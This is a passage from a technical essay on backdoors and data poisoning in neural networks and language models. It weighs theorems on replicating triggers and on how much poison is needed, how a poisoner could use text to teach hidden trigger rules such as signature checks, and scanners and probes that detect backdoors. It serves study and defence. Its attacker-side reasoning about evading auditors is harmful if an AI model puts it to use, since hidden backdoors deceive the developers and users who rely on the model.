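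A defender with no examples would have to guess among about $1.8\times10^{19}$ strings of 64 bits, which would take about 290,000 years on average at a million queries a second. The attacker therefore gets most of the practical benefit of cryptography without using any. He cannot keep the rule secret after its first observed use, but he may only want to use it once.

The password also shows why the choice of distribution matters. On uniformly random strings, a function that always answers "not a trigger" disagrees with the rule with probability only $2^{-64}$, so it would pass as a near-perfect reconstruction but never detect a trigger. De, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2012), in *Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation*, make the same point for learning theory in general, where always answering "no" has a small error if very few inputs satisfy the rule. Reconstruction is useful only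 if triggers make up a substantial share of $\mathcal{D}$, as they did in Kaneko's experiments but do not in a company's ordinary traffic.

An attacker can also plant a list of unrelated passwords so that the backdoor can be used many times. If he plants 10,000 and the defender has seen 100, the defender can block those but learns nothing about the rest. The theorem still holds, because the defender has far fewer examples than the attacker used, but to a defender who has seen only a few triggers the backdoor is effectively non-replicable. However, each password uses up some of the limited poisoned data the attacker can insert, and the list is finite, whereas a signing key can keep producing new triggers. The memorised weighted-sum labels suggest that models can hold such lists, though at an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87 many entries would presumably fail.

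Defenders can sometimes get a first example from the model. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that relies on backdoored models' tendency to leak their poison examples. It prompts a model to reproduce text it has memorised, picks out conspicuous strings and ranks them as possible triggers. It also looks for changes inside the model, such as attention that concentrates on the trigger and output that becomes much less random. A leaked password would give the defender the trigger itself, and leaked examples of a more general rule would provide the labelled triggers that Kaneko's defender needs.

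The scanner requires the model's files and works best if the backdoor always produces the same output. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and it has no formal guarantee. It may miss triggers that vary with the context if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that almost match the trigger. An attacker who chooses the poison to evade the scanner is therefore harder to catch than the attackers in the tests.

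Labels are easier to get if the defender can recognise the response the attacker wants from the model. He can then test any suspicious input by running the model on it in isolation and checking the output. Since this already identifies triggers, he hardly needs a reconstructed rule, except perhaps to search old logs with less compute. The same check would work against a contractor who had written a signature verifier into the weights, provided that its effect was equally easy to recognise. The theorem therefore matters less for backdoors with an obvious effect than for those whose response is, for example, a program with a subtle flaw. For the latter, the defender needs another source of labels, such as an investigation into past attacks.

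Reconstruction also requires someone to suspect a backdoor. An auditor who has a model but no triggers has nothing to feed into the learning procedure. The theorem gives him no way to determine whether the model is clean and no guarantee that he can make it misbehave. Kaneko suggests methods that remove backdoors without detecting them as the natural choice for defenders who cannot obtain representative triggers.

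### Repeating the attacker's training

The defender in the proof repeats the attacker's training, so he has to know the procedure and have enough compute to run it. The defender in Kaneko's experiments meets both conditions because he fine-tunes the same base model with the same settings.

Neither condition always holds. A company that trained its own model knows the architecture, the code and the starting weights. An outside auditor may know none of these, and a different kind of model might not learn the rule from the same number of examples. The guarantee covers the auditor only if the models he can train include those the attacker could have produced.

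An attacker who writes web pages also doesn't pay for the training run that installs the backdoor, but the defender would have to pay for the procedure in the proof. If the rule entered the model during pretraining, that procedure would require pretraining another model on labelled examples and enough clean text. This is efficient in the complexity-theoretic sense, since it takes no longer than the attack, but a company that has spent most of its computing budget on one model may not be able to afford it.

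A method that uses less compute will often be enough. Fine-tuning an existing model would probably recover a rule about sentence structure, because the model already represents sentence structure. The password requires no training. But these are judgements about particular rules, and the theorem does not guarantee that a small training run will be enough to learn a rule that took a large one to install.

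### Triggers unlike those in the training data

Both the lemma and the defender's guarantee require the inputs the model receives in use to come from the same distribution as the training inputs. The attacker may deliberately break this condition, for example by training the model on one kind of trigger and later using another that also happens to work.

*Lilith* (2026) studies this possibility for images and notes that a trigger need not look exactly like the training examples to activate a backdoor. According to the paper, it is not well enough understood when a backdoor spreads to a wider range of unseen triggers. A defender who learned the rule from triggers of the original kind might not recognise the new ones, because two models that agree on $\mathcal{D}$ can generalise differently outside it.

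The attacker also doesn't fully control which rule the model learns. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor planted in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a language model. The trigger was a short technical citation, and the experimenters expected the model to learn its general form and respond to any similar citation. They tested 42 alternative phrases from ten categories, including altered versions of the trigger and citations with parts missing, but the results pointed to a narrower pattern instead.

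Some of the attacker's triggers won't work if the model learns a narrower rule than he intended, while a broader rule gives him more triggers but also gives a defender more chances to find one by accident. Either way, labels computed from the intended rule would describe the backdoor less accurately than labels obtained by running the model. Kaneko's test with Piccolo partly allows for this, because its labels came from the model and its inputs did not come from the original distribution. Reconstruction still succeeded for rules with up to eight strings.

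### Examples chosen to reveal the key

The theorem assumes that the secret reaches the model only through labels, so it does not cover inputs optimised against the key. Kaneko acknowledges this limit and adds that every known cryptographic backdoor uses a channel other than labels, and that no known poisoning attack uses such a channel to obtain cryptographic hardness.

If an attacker can choose his examples for the weighted-sum rule instead of drawing them at random, he can work out a weight in the key from four labels. In the short version with the key $(5,\,2,\,11,\,6)$, he sets every number except the first to zero and lets the first be 1, 2, 4 and 8. Multiplying these by the weight 5 gives 5, 10, 20 and 40, which leave remainders of 5, 10, 4 and 8 after division by 16. The labels are therefore 0, 1, 0 and 1, and 0101 is the first weight, 5, in binary.

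Each of the other weights can be found with four more examples. For Kaneko's longer sequences, ten examples for each of 16 weights, 160 in all, would be enough. A learning algorithm designed to decode them could then classify every sequence correctly. A defender who had seen only random triggers would still have to solve Learning With Rounding, a hard problem, so he could not reconstruct the rule from 160 random examples, or from a million if the sequences were long enough.

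The proof fails here because the defender cannot repeat the attack. He can copy a procedure that uses random labelled inputs, but he cannot produce these special inputs with their labels unless he already knows the key or can ask whether inputs of his choice are triggers. The lemma therefore no longer rules out gradient descent learning the trigger rule, but the example does not show that it would. Gradient descent would have to learn that the 160 examples encode binary digits and then learn the whole calculation, which seems very unlikely.

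Someone who writes a web page can also state the rule in words instead of giving examples (declaration-based poisoning), and a capable model might act on the statement. The defender's procedure cannot imitate this either, because it starts only from labelled inputs. The theorem therefore covers the usual attacks on labelled fine-tuning data better than it covers pretraining, where whoever writes a page supplies both the inputs and the labels.

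Both routes leave evidence in the corpus, either the special examples or the stated rule, and a defender who found it could learn the key as easily as the model could. In the theorem, the defender succeeds without seeing the training data. Once the attacker can choose the text as well as the labels, whether the defender can reconstruct the rule may depend on access to that data.

### Recognising triggers without being able to make them

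Even when the theorem applies in full, it removes only part of the protection that a signature scheme offers. A defender who has reconstructed a rule can recognise triggers but may still be unable to make any, just as someone with only the verification key can check signatures but not forge them.

For some rules, this gap can be proved under cryptographic assumptions. De and colleagues study 3-CNF formulas, which consist of many conditions. Each condition forbids one combination of values for three bits of the input, such as all three being zero. An input satisfies the formula if it meets every condition.

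Such a formula is easy to learn from random inputs that satisfy it. The learner lists every possible condition on three bits and strikes out each one that some example breaks. It never strikes out a condition of the true formula, so any input that meets all the remaining conditions also satisfies the true formula. With enough examples, the remaining conditions also reject very few inputs that the true formula accepts. For inputs of 1,000 bits there are about 1.3 billion possible conditions, which a computer can easily check.

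Finding new inputs that satisfy the formula can be much harder. A computer checks a signature in a long series of simple steps, each combining two bits into one. Suppose a trigger must contain a message, a signature and the result of every step in checking that signature. Conditions on three bits can then verify each step and require that the last one accepts. Someone who has learned these conditions can check whether any given trigger is valid, but would have to forge a signature to produce a new trigger.

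De and colleagues, for example, prove that if certain signature schemes are secure, no subexponential-time algorithm can use random satisfying inputs of a 3-CNF formula to generate new ones that are close to uniformly distributed. Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* similarly describes probability distributions for which a learner can find out how likely any given outcome is but cannot feasibly produce outcomes with the right frequencies.

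A trigger rule of this form would be compatible with Kaneko's theorem. A defender with enough labelled triggers could learn to recognise new ones and block them at run time. But he could not make new triggers himself, so if he retrained the model to remove the backdoor, he could test it only with the triggers he had already collected. The attacker would keep the non-replicability that Goldwasser and colleagues obtained by writing a signature check into the weights.

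To plant the rule, the poisoner would need a network that learned the conditions accurately from examples. The elimination method never accepts a false signature, but a network trained by gradient descent might, and the defender could then make triggers.

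## What gradient descent can and cannot be taught through data

An attacker who sets the weights directly chooses the network he delivers, but a poisoner gets whatever network the company's training run produces. The poisoner can aim for particular weights, such as those of a network that contains a signature check, or he can aim for a behaviour and let training find weights that produce it. Aiming for a behaviour usually takes far less poison, but it fails if gradient descent cannot learn the behaviour from examples.

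### Holding training at chosen weights

Gradient descent stays at a set of weights $w$ only if the gradient there is zero, since otherwise the next step moves away. The clean data usually pull away from the weights that an attacker wants, so his poison has to pull back equally hard. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, call $w$ reachable if some choice of poison achieves this balance. With $\lambda$ for the poison's share of the training data and $g$ for average gradients at $w$, the condition is

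$$(1-\lambda)\,g_{\text{clean}}(w)+\lambda\,g_{\text{poison}}(w)=0.$$

Suppose the clean gradient has length 0.2 and a poisoned example can contribute a gradient of length at most 1 in the opposite direction. The poisoned share $\lambda$ must then satisfy $\lambda\ge 0.2(1-\lambda)$, so it must be at least one sixth. If the corpus has a million clean examples, the poisoner has to add at least 200,000 poisoned ones. With fewer, he cannot hold training at $w$, however much computing power he uses to choose them.

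How much one training example can influence a model's weights depends on the loss function. With squared error, that influence grows without limit as the example's label moves away from the model's prediction, so an attacker who poisons any fraction of the data, however small, can hold a linear model at any weights. The poisoned labels may have to be extreme, which would make them easy to notice.

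The logistic loss, a common choice for classifiers, levels off once the model confidently predicts an example's label. Lu and colleagues show that this creates a threshold for how much poisoned data is needed to train a linear classifier to have weights $w$. Clean examples that $w$ classifies wrongly pull the weights towards zero, and a poisoned example can pull them outwards along $w$ with a strength of at most about 0.28. If $w$ gave every clean example the wrong label with 88 per cent confidence, the poisoner would need more than six poisoned examples for each clean one to offset their pull. At 62 per cent confidence, the poisoner would need slightly more than one.

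For neural networks, poisoning cannot work below the threshold and may still fail above it, because a zero gradient at $w$ does not ensure that training will reach $w$ from its starting point. The threshold also falls as the number of possible answers rises. By the same formula, an example could pull about 30 times as hard in a model that chooses among 100,000 tokens as in one that chooses between two labels.

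An earlier version of the paper, *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), describes experiments with five image classifiers. Lu and colleagues first overwrote each classifier's weights directly to lower its accuracy. They then searched for poison that would cancel the clean gradient at the overwritten weights. The estimated thresholds ranged from 0.98 to 2.48 poisoned images for each clean one. (These estimates use the formula for two classes, which predicted the results better. The limits that they prove for many classes are between 4 and 11 times lower.)

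A small amount of poison did most of the damage that overwriting the weights did. On CIFAR-10, overwriting the weights lowered the classifier's accuracy by 21.7 percentage points. Poison amounting to 3 per cent of the clean data lowered it by 13.7 points, even though the estimated threshold for reaching those weights through poisoning was 129 per cent.

An attacker who cares about only a few weights may have an easier task. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) trained a text generator to rewrite Wikipedia passages so that they would leave a QR code in GPT-2, a small language model. Each square in the 21-by-21 code represented the direction in which one output weight should move. After 96 training steps on 98,304 passages, the directions in which the weights had moved formed a code that a scanner could read.

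This took complete control over the data in those 96 steps and detailed knowledge of how GPT-2 would respond. The result comes from a single run, and a QR code remains readable even if some squares are wrong. Still, the code has 441 squares, more than the 256 needed for a 256-bit key, so text can in principle carry a key into chosen weights. To use the key, the network would also need a circuit that computes with it.

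### When poisoned data can imitate false gradients

In federated learning, each participant computes a gradient from local data and sends the gradient, not the data, to a central server. A dishonest participant can send any numbers, including gradients that no data would produce, and so seems to have more power than an attacker who controls only training data.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in certain systems, poisoned data can move a common model as close as the attacker likes to any target he could reach by sending false gradients that converge. Each participant in these systems trains a personal model, and a penalty keeps the common model close to all the personal ones. An attacker whose false gradients converge could have achieved the same result by submitting one fixed, dishonest personal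 model. He can get honest training to produce a model as close to that one as he likes by using the dishonest model to label enough training examples.

The proof requires convex losses, which have no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck. It also requires that a participant who supplies enough honest data recovers the model he prefers. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression meet this second condition. Deep networks generally do not, because swapping two nodes changes the weights but not the function, so there is no single preferred set of weights to recover. The theory can still apply to the last layer if the earlier layers are fixed and the attacker can find inputs that produce any internal representation he wants.

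In one of these systems, a single participant can move the common model wherever he likes. This seems to conflict with the thresholds of Lu and colleagues, but the difference again comes from how strongly a participant can pull on the common model. If the penalty is the squared distance between the common and personal models, he pulls harder the further away he places his own. In linear regression he then needs only one poisoned example, although its size grows with the number of participants and a simple check for outliers could catch it. If the penalty is the distance itself, his pull is limited. On MNIST, one attacker who sent false gradients overcame ten honest participants under the squared penalty but failed under the unsquared one.

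*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tries the conversion on neural networks, where no equivalence theorem applies. The attacker wants to make the model useless. At every training step he computes the false gradient he would like to send, then searches for images that produce a similar one. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the weights of a typical network, so he cannot imitate every gradient.

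With ordinary gradient descent and 1 per cent poison, three of four training runs diverged. The attack did much less against Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step and that developers commonly use, in some variant, to train language models. Even with 20 per cent poison, the best validation accuracy fell only from 67 to between 61 and 63 per cent. When the attacker sent false gradients directly instead of poisoning data, a 1 per cent share reduced accuracy under Adam to the level of guessing.

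Poisoned data can therefore do some of what false gradients do to a neural network, but less reliably. The attacker that Bouaziz and colleagues study also sees the current weights at every step and responds with new poison, which someone who publishes web pages cannot do.

### Room for a second behaviour

A backdoor does not require any particular weights. Large networks have many settings of the weights that work almost equally well on clean data, and the clean gradient at these settings is close to zero. If its length is 0.0001 instead of 0.2, the share of poison needed in the earlier example falls from one in six to about one in 10,000. A backdoored model behaves normally on clean inputs, so the clean data do little to counteract the poison.

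*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) determines when a class of functions can be backdoored. The poisoner takes ordinary examples, adds a trigger that leaves the correct answer unchanged, and attaches the wrong label. The learner picks any function in the class that fits all the training data, clean and poisoned. Manoj and Blum define the memorization capacity as the number of separate groups of unrealistic inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way while still classifying real inputs correctly. They prove that the poisoner can succeed if and only if this capacity, counted over groups of triggered inputs, is at least one. With a capacity of $k$, he can plant $k$ backdoors at once.

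For example, a linear classifier might take images of 1,000 pixels, ten of which are always black (zero) in real images. The clean data don't constrain the weights of these ten pixels, which leaves room for at least ten backdoors. The poisoner can submit images in which one of these pixels is white and the label is wrong. To fit them, the learner has to give that pixel a large enough weight to override the rest of the image. If there are many unused directions, even a trigger chosen at random will probably work, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the real images.

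Manoj and Blum also describe a case that leaves the learner no room for a backdoor. In it, real inputs fill a solid convex region, and the classifier divides that region with a plane through a fixed point. Any tilt of the plane to fit a backdoor would misclassify some real inputs.

The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, $\varepsilon$ the share of triggers that may fail and $\delta$ the probability that the attack as a whole fails. The size of the clean dataset does not appear. The learner fits every example, and clean examples cannot outvote poisoned ones about inputs that no clean example resembles. If 1,000 poisoned examples are enough in a corpus of a million, they are also enough in a corpus of a billion.

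This result explains why an attack might depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, but it does not predict that number for a language model. The bound is enormous for a class with billions of parameters. Web text also contains contradictions that no model can fit exactly, and developers usually stop training long before a model has memorised all its training data.

The theorem also assumes that the learner finds a function that fits the data. Gradient descent generally finds one when the backdoor is triggered by a word. Hand-built circuits show that a network can implement a cryptographic rule, but a poisoner still depends on gradient descent to find that implementation.

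### Rules that leave almost no signal in the gradient

Parity is the standard example of a rule that a network can represent but has difficulty learning. The secret is a set $S$ of positions in a string of $n$ bits, and an input is a trigger if it has an odd number of ones in those positions. If $S$ consists of positions 1, 3 and 4, the string 10110 is a trigger because it has three ones there. Changing any one of these three bits changes whether the string is a trigger, and the other two bits have no effect.

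*Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (2018) reports an experiment with a network whose weights the experimenters set by hand to compute parity. They added random noise to the weights and then trained the network on correctly labelled examples. Training restored the correct solution when the noise was small, but when the weights started further from that solution, the error on test inputs stayed large, even though the network was capable of computing parity.

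The reason lies in how the gradient depends on the secret. Let the label $\chi_S(x)$ be $-1$ for triggers and $+1$ for other inputs. Each coordinate of the gradient is an average over examples, and $S$ affects it only through the average of $\chi_S(x)$ multiplied by some quantity $\varphi(x)$ that the network computes. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they have no correlation with each other. For uniformly random inputs, it follows that

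$$\sum_{S}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\chi_S(x)\,\varphi(x)\bigr]\Bigr)^2=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\varphi(x)^2\bigr].$$

If $\varphi$ stays between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is at most 1, so the squared correlations for all $2^n$ possible secrets sum to at most 1. For $n=100$, the typical secret has a correlation of at most about $2^{-50}$, or $10^{-15}$. Sampling noise would hide an effect this small unless the batch contained around $10^{30}$ examples. Gradient descent therefore moves in almost the same direction whichever set is the secret one.

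A statistical-query algorithm learns about the data only through averages, each with some small error. No efficient algorithm of this kind can learn parities over an unknown set of input bits. Gradient descent on large batches is close to a statistical-query algorithm, but this result does not settle what it can do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the gradient is nearly independent of that set. As *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) explains, that alone does not show that training fails, because the gradients from individual examples contain enough information to reconstruct the parity.

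Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, supply a proof for gradient descent with some random noise in its steps. They show that its error rate on new inputs is at least

$$\frac12-\frac{J}{\sigma}\Bigl(\frac1m+C\Bigr)^{1/4},$$

where $m$ is the batch size and $\sigma$ the amount of noise. $J$ measures roughly how far training would move the weights if the labels were random, and $C$ is the average squared correlation between two rules drawn from the family. For parities with an unknown set, $C$ is practically zero. With $J/\sigma=10$ and batches of 100 million examples, the error would be at least 0.4, hardly better than guessing. With one example per batch, the formula gives a negative number and so excludes nothing.

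Parities that involve few positions are much easier to learn. If the secret is a set of three positions out of 100, there are only 161,700 possibilities, and the correlations are large enough for gradient descent to use. With ten positions, there are about $1.7\times10^{13}$ possibilities. Abbe and Sandon conclude that noisy gradient descent on large batches can learn such parities efficiently only if the number of relevant positions stays constant as the strings grow longer.

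A long parity would be a poor trigger rule even if the attacker could install it, because a defender with little more than 100 labelled strings of 100 bits could find the secret set by solving linear equations. Gradient descent does not use this method. The poisoner wants a rule that gradient descent can learn and a defender cannot. A defender cannot find the weighted-sum rule that Kaneko tested by solving linear equations, but gradient descent also failed to learn it.

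### Starting weights that make learning possible

Whether gradient descent learns a parity can depend on the starting weights. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) cites work in which a network learns the parity of all its input bits if every weight in the first layer starts at 1. The paper proves that limited-precision gradient descent on a two-layer network with Gaussian starting weights cannot learn parities of nearly all the bits, at least with one loss function.

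Abbe and Sandon go much further, showing that if some efficient algorithm can learn a family of rules from examples, gradient descent can learn it too, given a suitable network and suitable starting weights that do not depend on which rule in the family is correct. They set up the network to run the other algorithm. Each training step stores information about one example by changing certain weights, and the rest of the network computes with the stored information. For parity, the network could in effect solve the linear equations.

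The construction needs small batches, because averaging over many examples would erase the details the network has to store. Abbe and Sandon show that it still works with enough gradient noise to prevent large-batch gradient descent from learning parity.

This theorem rules out any general proof that gradient descent cannot learn a rule that some other efficient method can learn. Such a proof has to assume something about the network, the starting weights or the batches. But the theorem gives a poisoner no way to meet its conditions, because the company chooses the architecture and draws the starting weights at random, and a network set up to run learning algorithms would be a very unusual choice. The theorem also doesn't help the poisoner teach rules that no efficient algorithm can learn from labelled examples, so it doesn't contradict Kaneko's result.

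Ordinary language-model training falls between these extremes. Developers use large batches, but a batch may contain only one poisoned page, and the ordinary pages around it act as noise. Fine-tuning also starts from a pretrained model, whose weights already support many kinds of computation. A poisoner who publishes web pages can influence those weights a little, but far less than someone who designs them. Neither of Abbe and Sandon's theorems directly covers this situation.

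### Text that shows the intermediate steps

A poisoner who writes whole documents can show how a rule produces each answer, so gradient descent does not have to discover the rule from the answers alone. For the string 10110 with the secret positions 1, 3 and 4, he could add a running total that switches between 0 and 1 whenever a secret position holds a 1. The total would be 1 after position 1, 0 after position 3 and 1 after position 4.

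This makes the search much smaller, because each new total depends on only two values, the previous total and one input bit. With 100 input bits there are about 5,000 possible pairs, compared with $2^{100}$ possible secret sets. The right pair predicts the next total perfectly, which is a strong enough signal for gradient descent to find.

Kim and Suzuki proved in 2024 that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single gradient step if it is trained on the intermediate parities and sees the correct earlier steps while predicting the next. Without intermediate steps, gradient methods of limited precision need very many iterations. Malach had proved a broader result in 2023, that even linear next-token predictors can learn any function a computer can calculate efficiently, provided the training text spells out the calculation in small enough steps.

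These theorems show that parity is not the obstacle it seemed to be, at least for text that an author can write freely. Kaneko's lemma does not cover them, because a defender who has only the final labels cannot write out the intermediate steps.

Giving this extra help exposes the poisoner's secret. A page that shows the running totals also reveals which positions matter, and for parity those positions are the whole key. Anyone who finds enough of these pages can recognise triggers and make new ones.

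In these results, the model writes out the intermediate steps before it answers, so a company that reads the full output could see it checking for the trigger. A deep network might learn to do the steps internally, but the theorems do not guarantee that training would produce such a network.

### Could text alone teach a network to check signatures?

Digital signatures avoid the worst part of this problem because checking one requires only the public verification key. A poisoner could therefore publish complete worked checks without giving others the ability to make triggers. Malach's theorem suggests that a model could in principle learn to check signatures from such text, since checking is an efficient calculation. But the theorem applies to a simple model trained on text that shows every step, so it is little guide to what a large model would learn from a few such pages among billions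 of others.

The network would have to learn to find the message and the signature in an input, recall the verification key exactly, calculate whether the signature is valid, and make its behaviour depend on the result. Recalling a key of a few hundred bits is probably the easiest part, since language models memorise longer strings. The calculation doesn't have to be deep either, as the lattice-based check of Goldwasser and colleagues needs only four layers.

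Accuracy would be much harder, because one wrong bit in the middle of a signature check usually makes the result wrong, while ordinary language tolerates small mistakes. If a check took 10,000 steps and the network performed each step correctly 99.99 per cent of the time, it would complete only about 37 per cent of its checks without an error. Examples that showed only whether a signature was valid would not help much, because signature schemes commonly scramble the message first with a function whose output looks random. The examples would have to show the intermediate steps, or the network would have to know the algorithm already from other text.

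The trained network would also have to reject almost everything except valid signatures. The proof of non-replicability in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* assumes strongly unforgeable signatures, meaning that nobody without the signing key can produce even a second signature for a message that already has one. If the network accepted signatures with a few wrong characters, anyone who had seen one trigger could make others by altering it slightly. The backdoor would still work, but other people could replicate it, which the poisoner used signatures to prevent.

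An auditor who could only query the model would have little chance of finding an accurately learned signature check, though a loosely learned one might respond to made-up strings. An auditor who could read the weights might find the key or the circuit. No proof in the work discussed here rules this out, because the proofs about hidden signature checks concern attackers who install the check themselves.

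The training data would give a defender a better chance of detecting the backdoor. Worked examples that all use the same verification key would be unusual text, and he could use that key to recognise triggers at run time. If the model wrote out its calculation before answering, he could also find the verification step in its output.

A model that can run programs would not need to learn the arithmetic, because it could run the check in ordinary software. The poisoner would only have to teach it when to do so. The check would happen outside the weights, in a call that the company could record or block. Kaneko excludes such combined systems from his theorem and treats them as a matter of controlling what the model may connect to.

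Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic hardness, but his experiment does not show that a trained signature check is impossible. The experiment used a different rule and trained the models only on final answers, without the intermediate steps that make parity learnable.

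## What can be hidden from an auditor of the data or the weights

A contractor who writes a signature check into finished weights leaves nothing in the training data for an auditor to find. An attacker who publishes poisoned web pages changes both the training data and the model, so he has to get past an inspection of each. He also depends on training to install the backdoor. If gradient descent always left a recognisable mark on poisoned models, no data poisoner could achieve white-box undetectability, however carefully he wrote his pages.

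### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reported that poisoned training data can leave a mark in image classifiers. The later layers of a classifier turn each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, which the last layer uses to assign a label. In a poisoned classifier, the representations of poisoned images stand apart from those of clean images with the same label. The raw pixels show no such separation. Tran and colleagues argue that because the trigger alone predicts the attacker's label, training amplifies whatever part of the representation responds to the trigger.

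Their defence takes all the training images with one label and finds the direction $v$ along which the representations vary most. With $R(x)$ for the representation of image $x$ and $\bar R$ for the average, each image gets the score

$$\tau(x)=\langle R(x)-\bar R,\ v\rangle^2.$$

The defender deletes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poisoned images, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average representations of clean and poisoned images, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that this direction separates the two groups almost completely if

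$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The guarantee requires the averages to be about 11 standard deviations apart when 5 per cent of the examples are poisoned, and about 2,450 when one in a million is. The method may still work when this condition fails, but the guarantee helps little against small amounts of poison in a large corpus.

In Tran and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned images were enough to make CIFAR-10 classifiers misclassify about 90 per cent of triggered images. After one round of deletion and retraining, the misclassification rate was typically within one percentage point of a clean network's. They concluded that to create an undetectable attack, someone would have to rule out such signatures or show that training never creates them. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on this work when they remark that a poisoner's backdoor would likely be detectable.

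An efficient test that catches one poisoning attack shows only that this attack is detectable. Showing that every poisoning attack is detectable would require tests that catch all of them, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

Attackers soon found poison that the spectral test missed. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack in which the poisoned images don't display the trigger. The experimenters used the test to pick out 135 suspects from 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned. For most pairs of classes, it caught none of the poisoned images, although a random selection of 135 would have caught about 17.

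The test can also miss simpler attacks. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues tried it on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. In three of them, the retrained network still classified only 13 to 31 per cent of triggered images correctly, against about 85 per cent of clean images. All three used mislabelled images, as in the original experiments. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite an attack that Qi and colleagues designed in 2022 to prevent the representations from separating.

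Another difficulty with the inference is that the spectral test computes representations of the poisoned examples, so an auditor who has only the weights cannot run it. Even if the test caught every known attack, it would not show whether a poisoner can hide from such an auditor.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral signature method to models that process program code. Every attack tested succeeded completely, even at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent.

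### Scanners for language models

Since auditors of language models often lack the training data, several recent methods start from the weights. Microsoft's scanner, which looks for triggers in text that the model has memorised, is one of the few with published error rates. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 47 backdoored models. The scanner detected 36 of 41 that gave a fixed response to their trigger and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

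The scanner needs to recover only part of a trigger. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. When the scanner missed a backdoor, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or left it out of its ten best candidates.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' search assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the response. But its final step uses one score for fixed responses and another for insecure code, and an auditor looking for a subtle political slant would need a different one. The models had also learned their backdoors in fine-tuning, and a model pretrained on data containing a few poisoned pages might memorize them less well.

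Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorised poison in a model they had backdoored. Their method doesn't depend on memorisation, but it needs a second model that the auditor trusts to be clean. The auditor fine-tunes this second model to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly contain no triggers, so the second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The auditor then looks for other prompts on which the two models' activations differ.

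One backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for a series of novels. Its triggers produced a difference about 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with about 4 for prompts close to a trigger. For a backdoor that required two conditions at once, the figures were 7 and 4. Prompts close to a trigger can therefore help an auditor find it, but the difference may be small.

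The method ranks prompts by how suspicious they are and does not classify models as clean or backdoored, so it has no error rate comparable to the scanner's. Haselhorst and colleagues measured how well the ten highest-ranked of 518 groups of prompts matched the backdoor. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, planted backdoors scored from about 0.3 to 0.74, compared with about 0.02 for a random order. The experimenters had specified some of the pool's topics by hand to be near the triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain such topics. An auditor whose prompts had nothing to do with the backdoor would learn less.

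They also tested an attacker who knows the method and adds a penalty to the training loss to keep the suspect model's activations close to those of the public model. He could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. A poisoner cannot add this penalty because the company chooses the loss, so he would have to find training examples that had the same effect.

A larger test gave less encouraging results. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their auditor has the weights and knows which misbehaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that overcome a model's safety training without using the backdoor.

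Testing candidate strings one at a time found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but Hughes and colleagues had included the true trigger in the list, among about 24,000 randomly chosen tokens. An auditor without such a list could still find single-token triggers by testing the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, with 150 test prompts for each, that would take 15 million queries. There are $10^{25}$ possible triggers made of five arbitrary tokens from that vocabulary. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, although unusual vulnerability to jailbreaks can be a warning sign.

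A trigger can be hard to find even when it is a meaningful situation rather than an arbitrary string. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known misbehaviour to the situation that sets it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Signals that appear when a trigger arrives

An auditor can often learn more from a model while it is processing a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, have detected imminent misbehaviour in deliberately backdoored models with an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen input that is about to cause misbehaviour gets a higher score than a randomly chosen input that is not. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting statements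 that did not contain the trigger.

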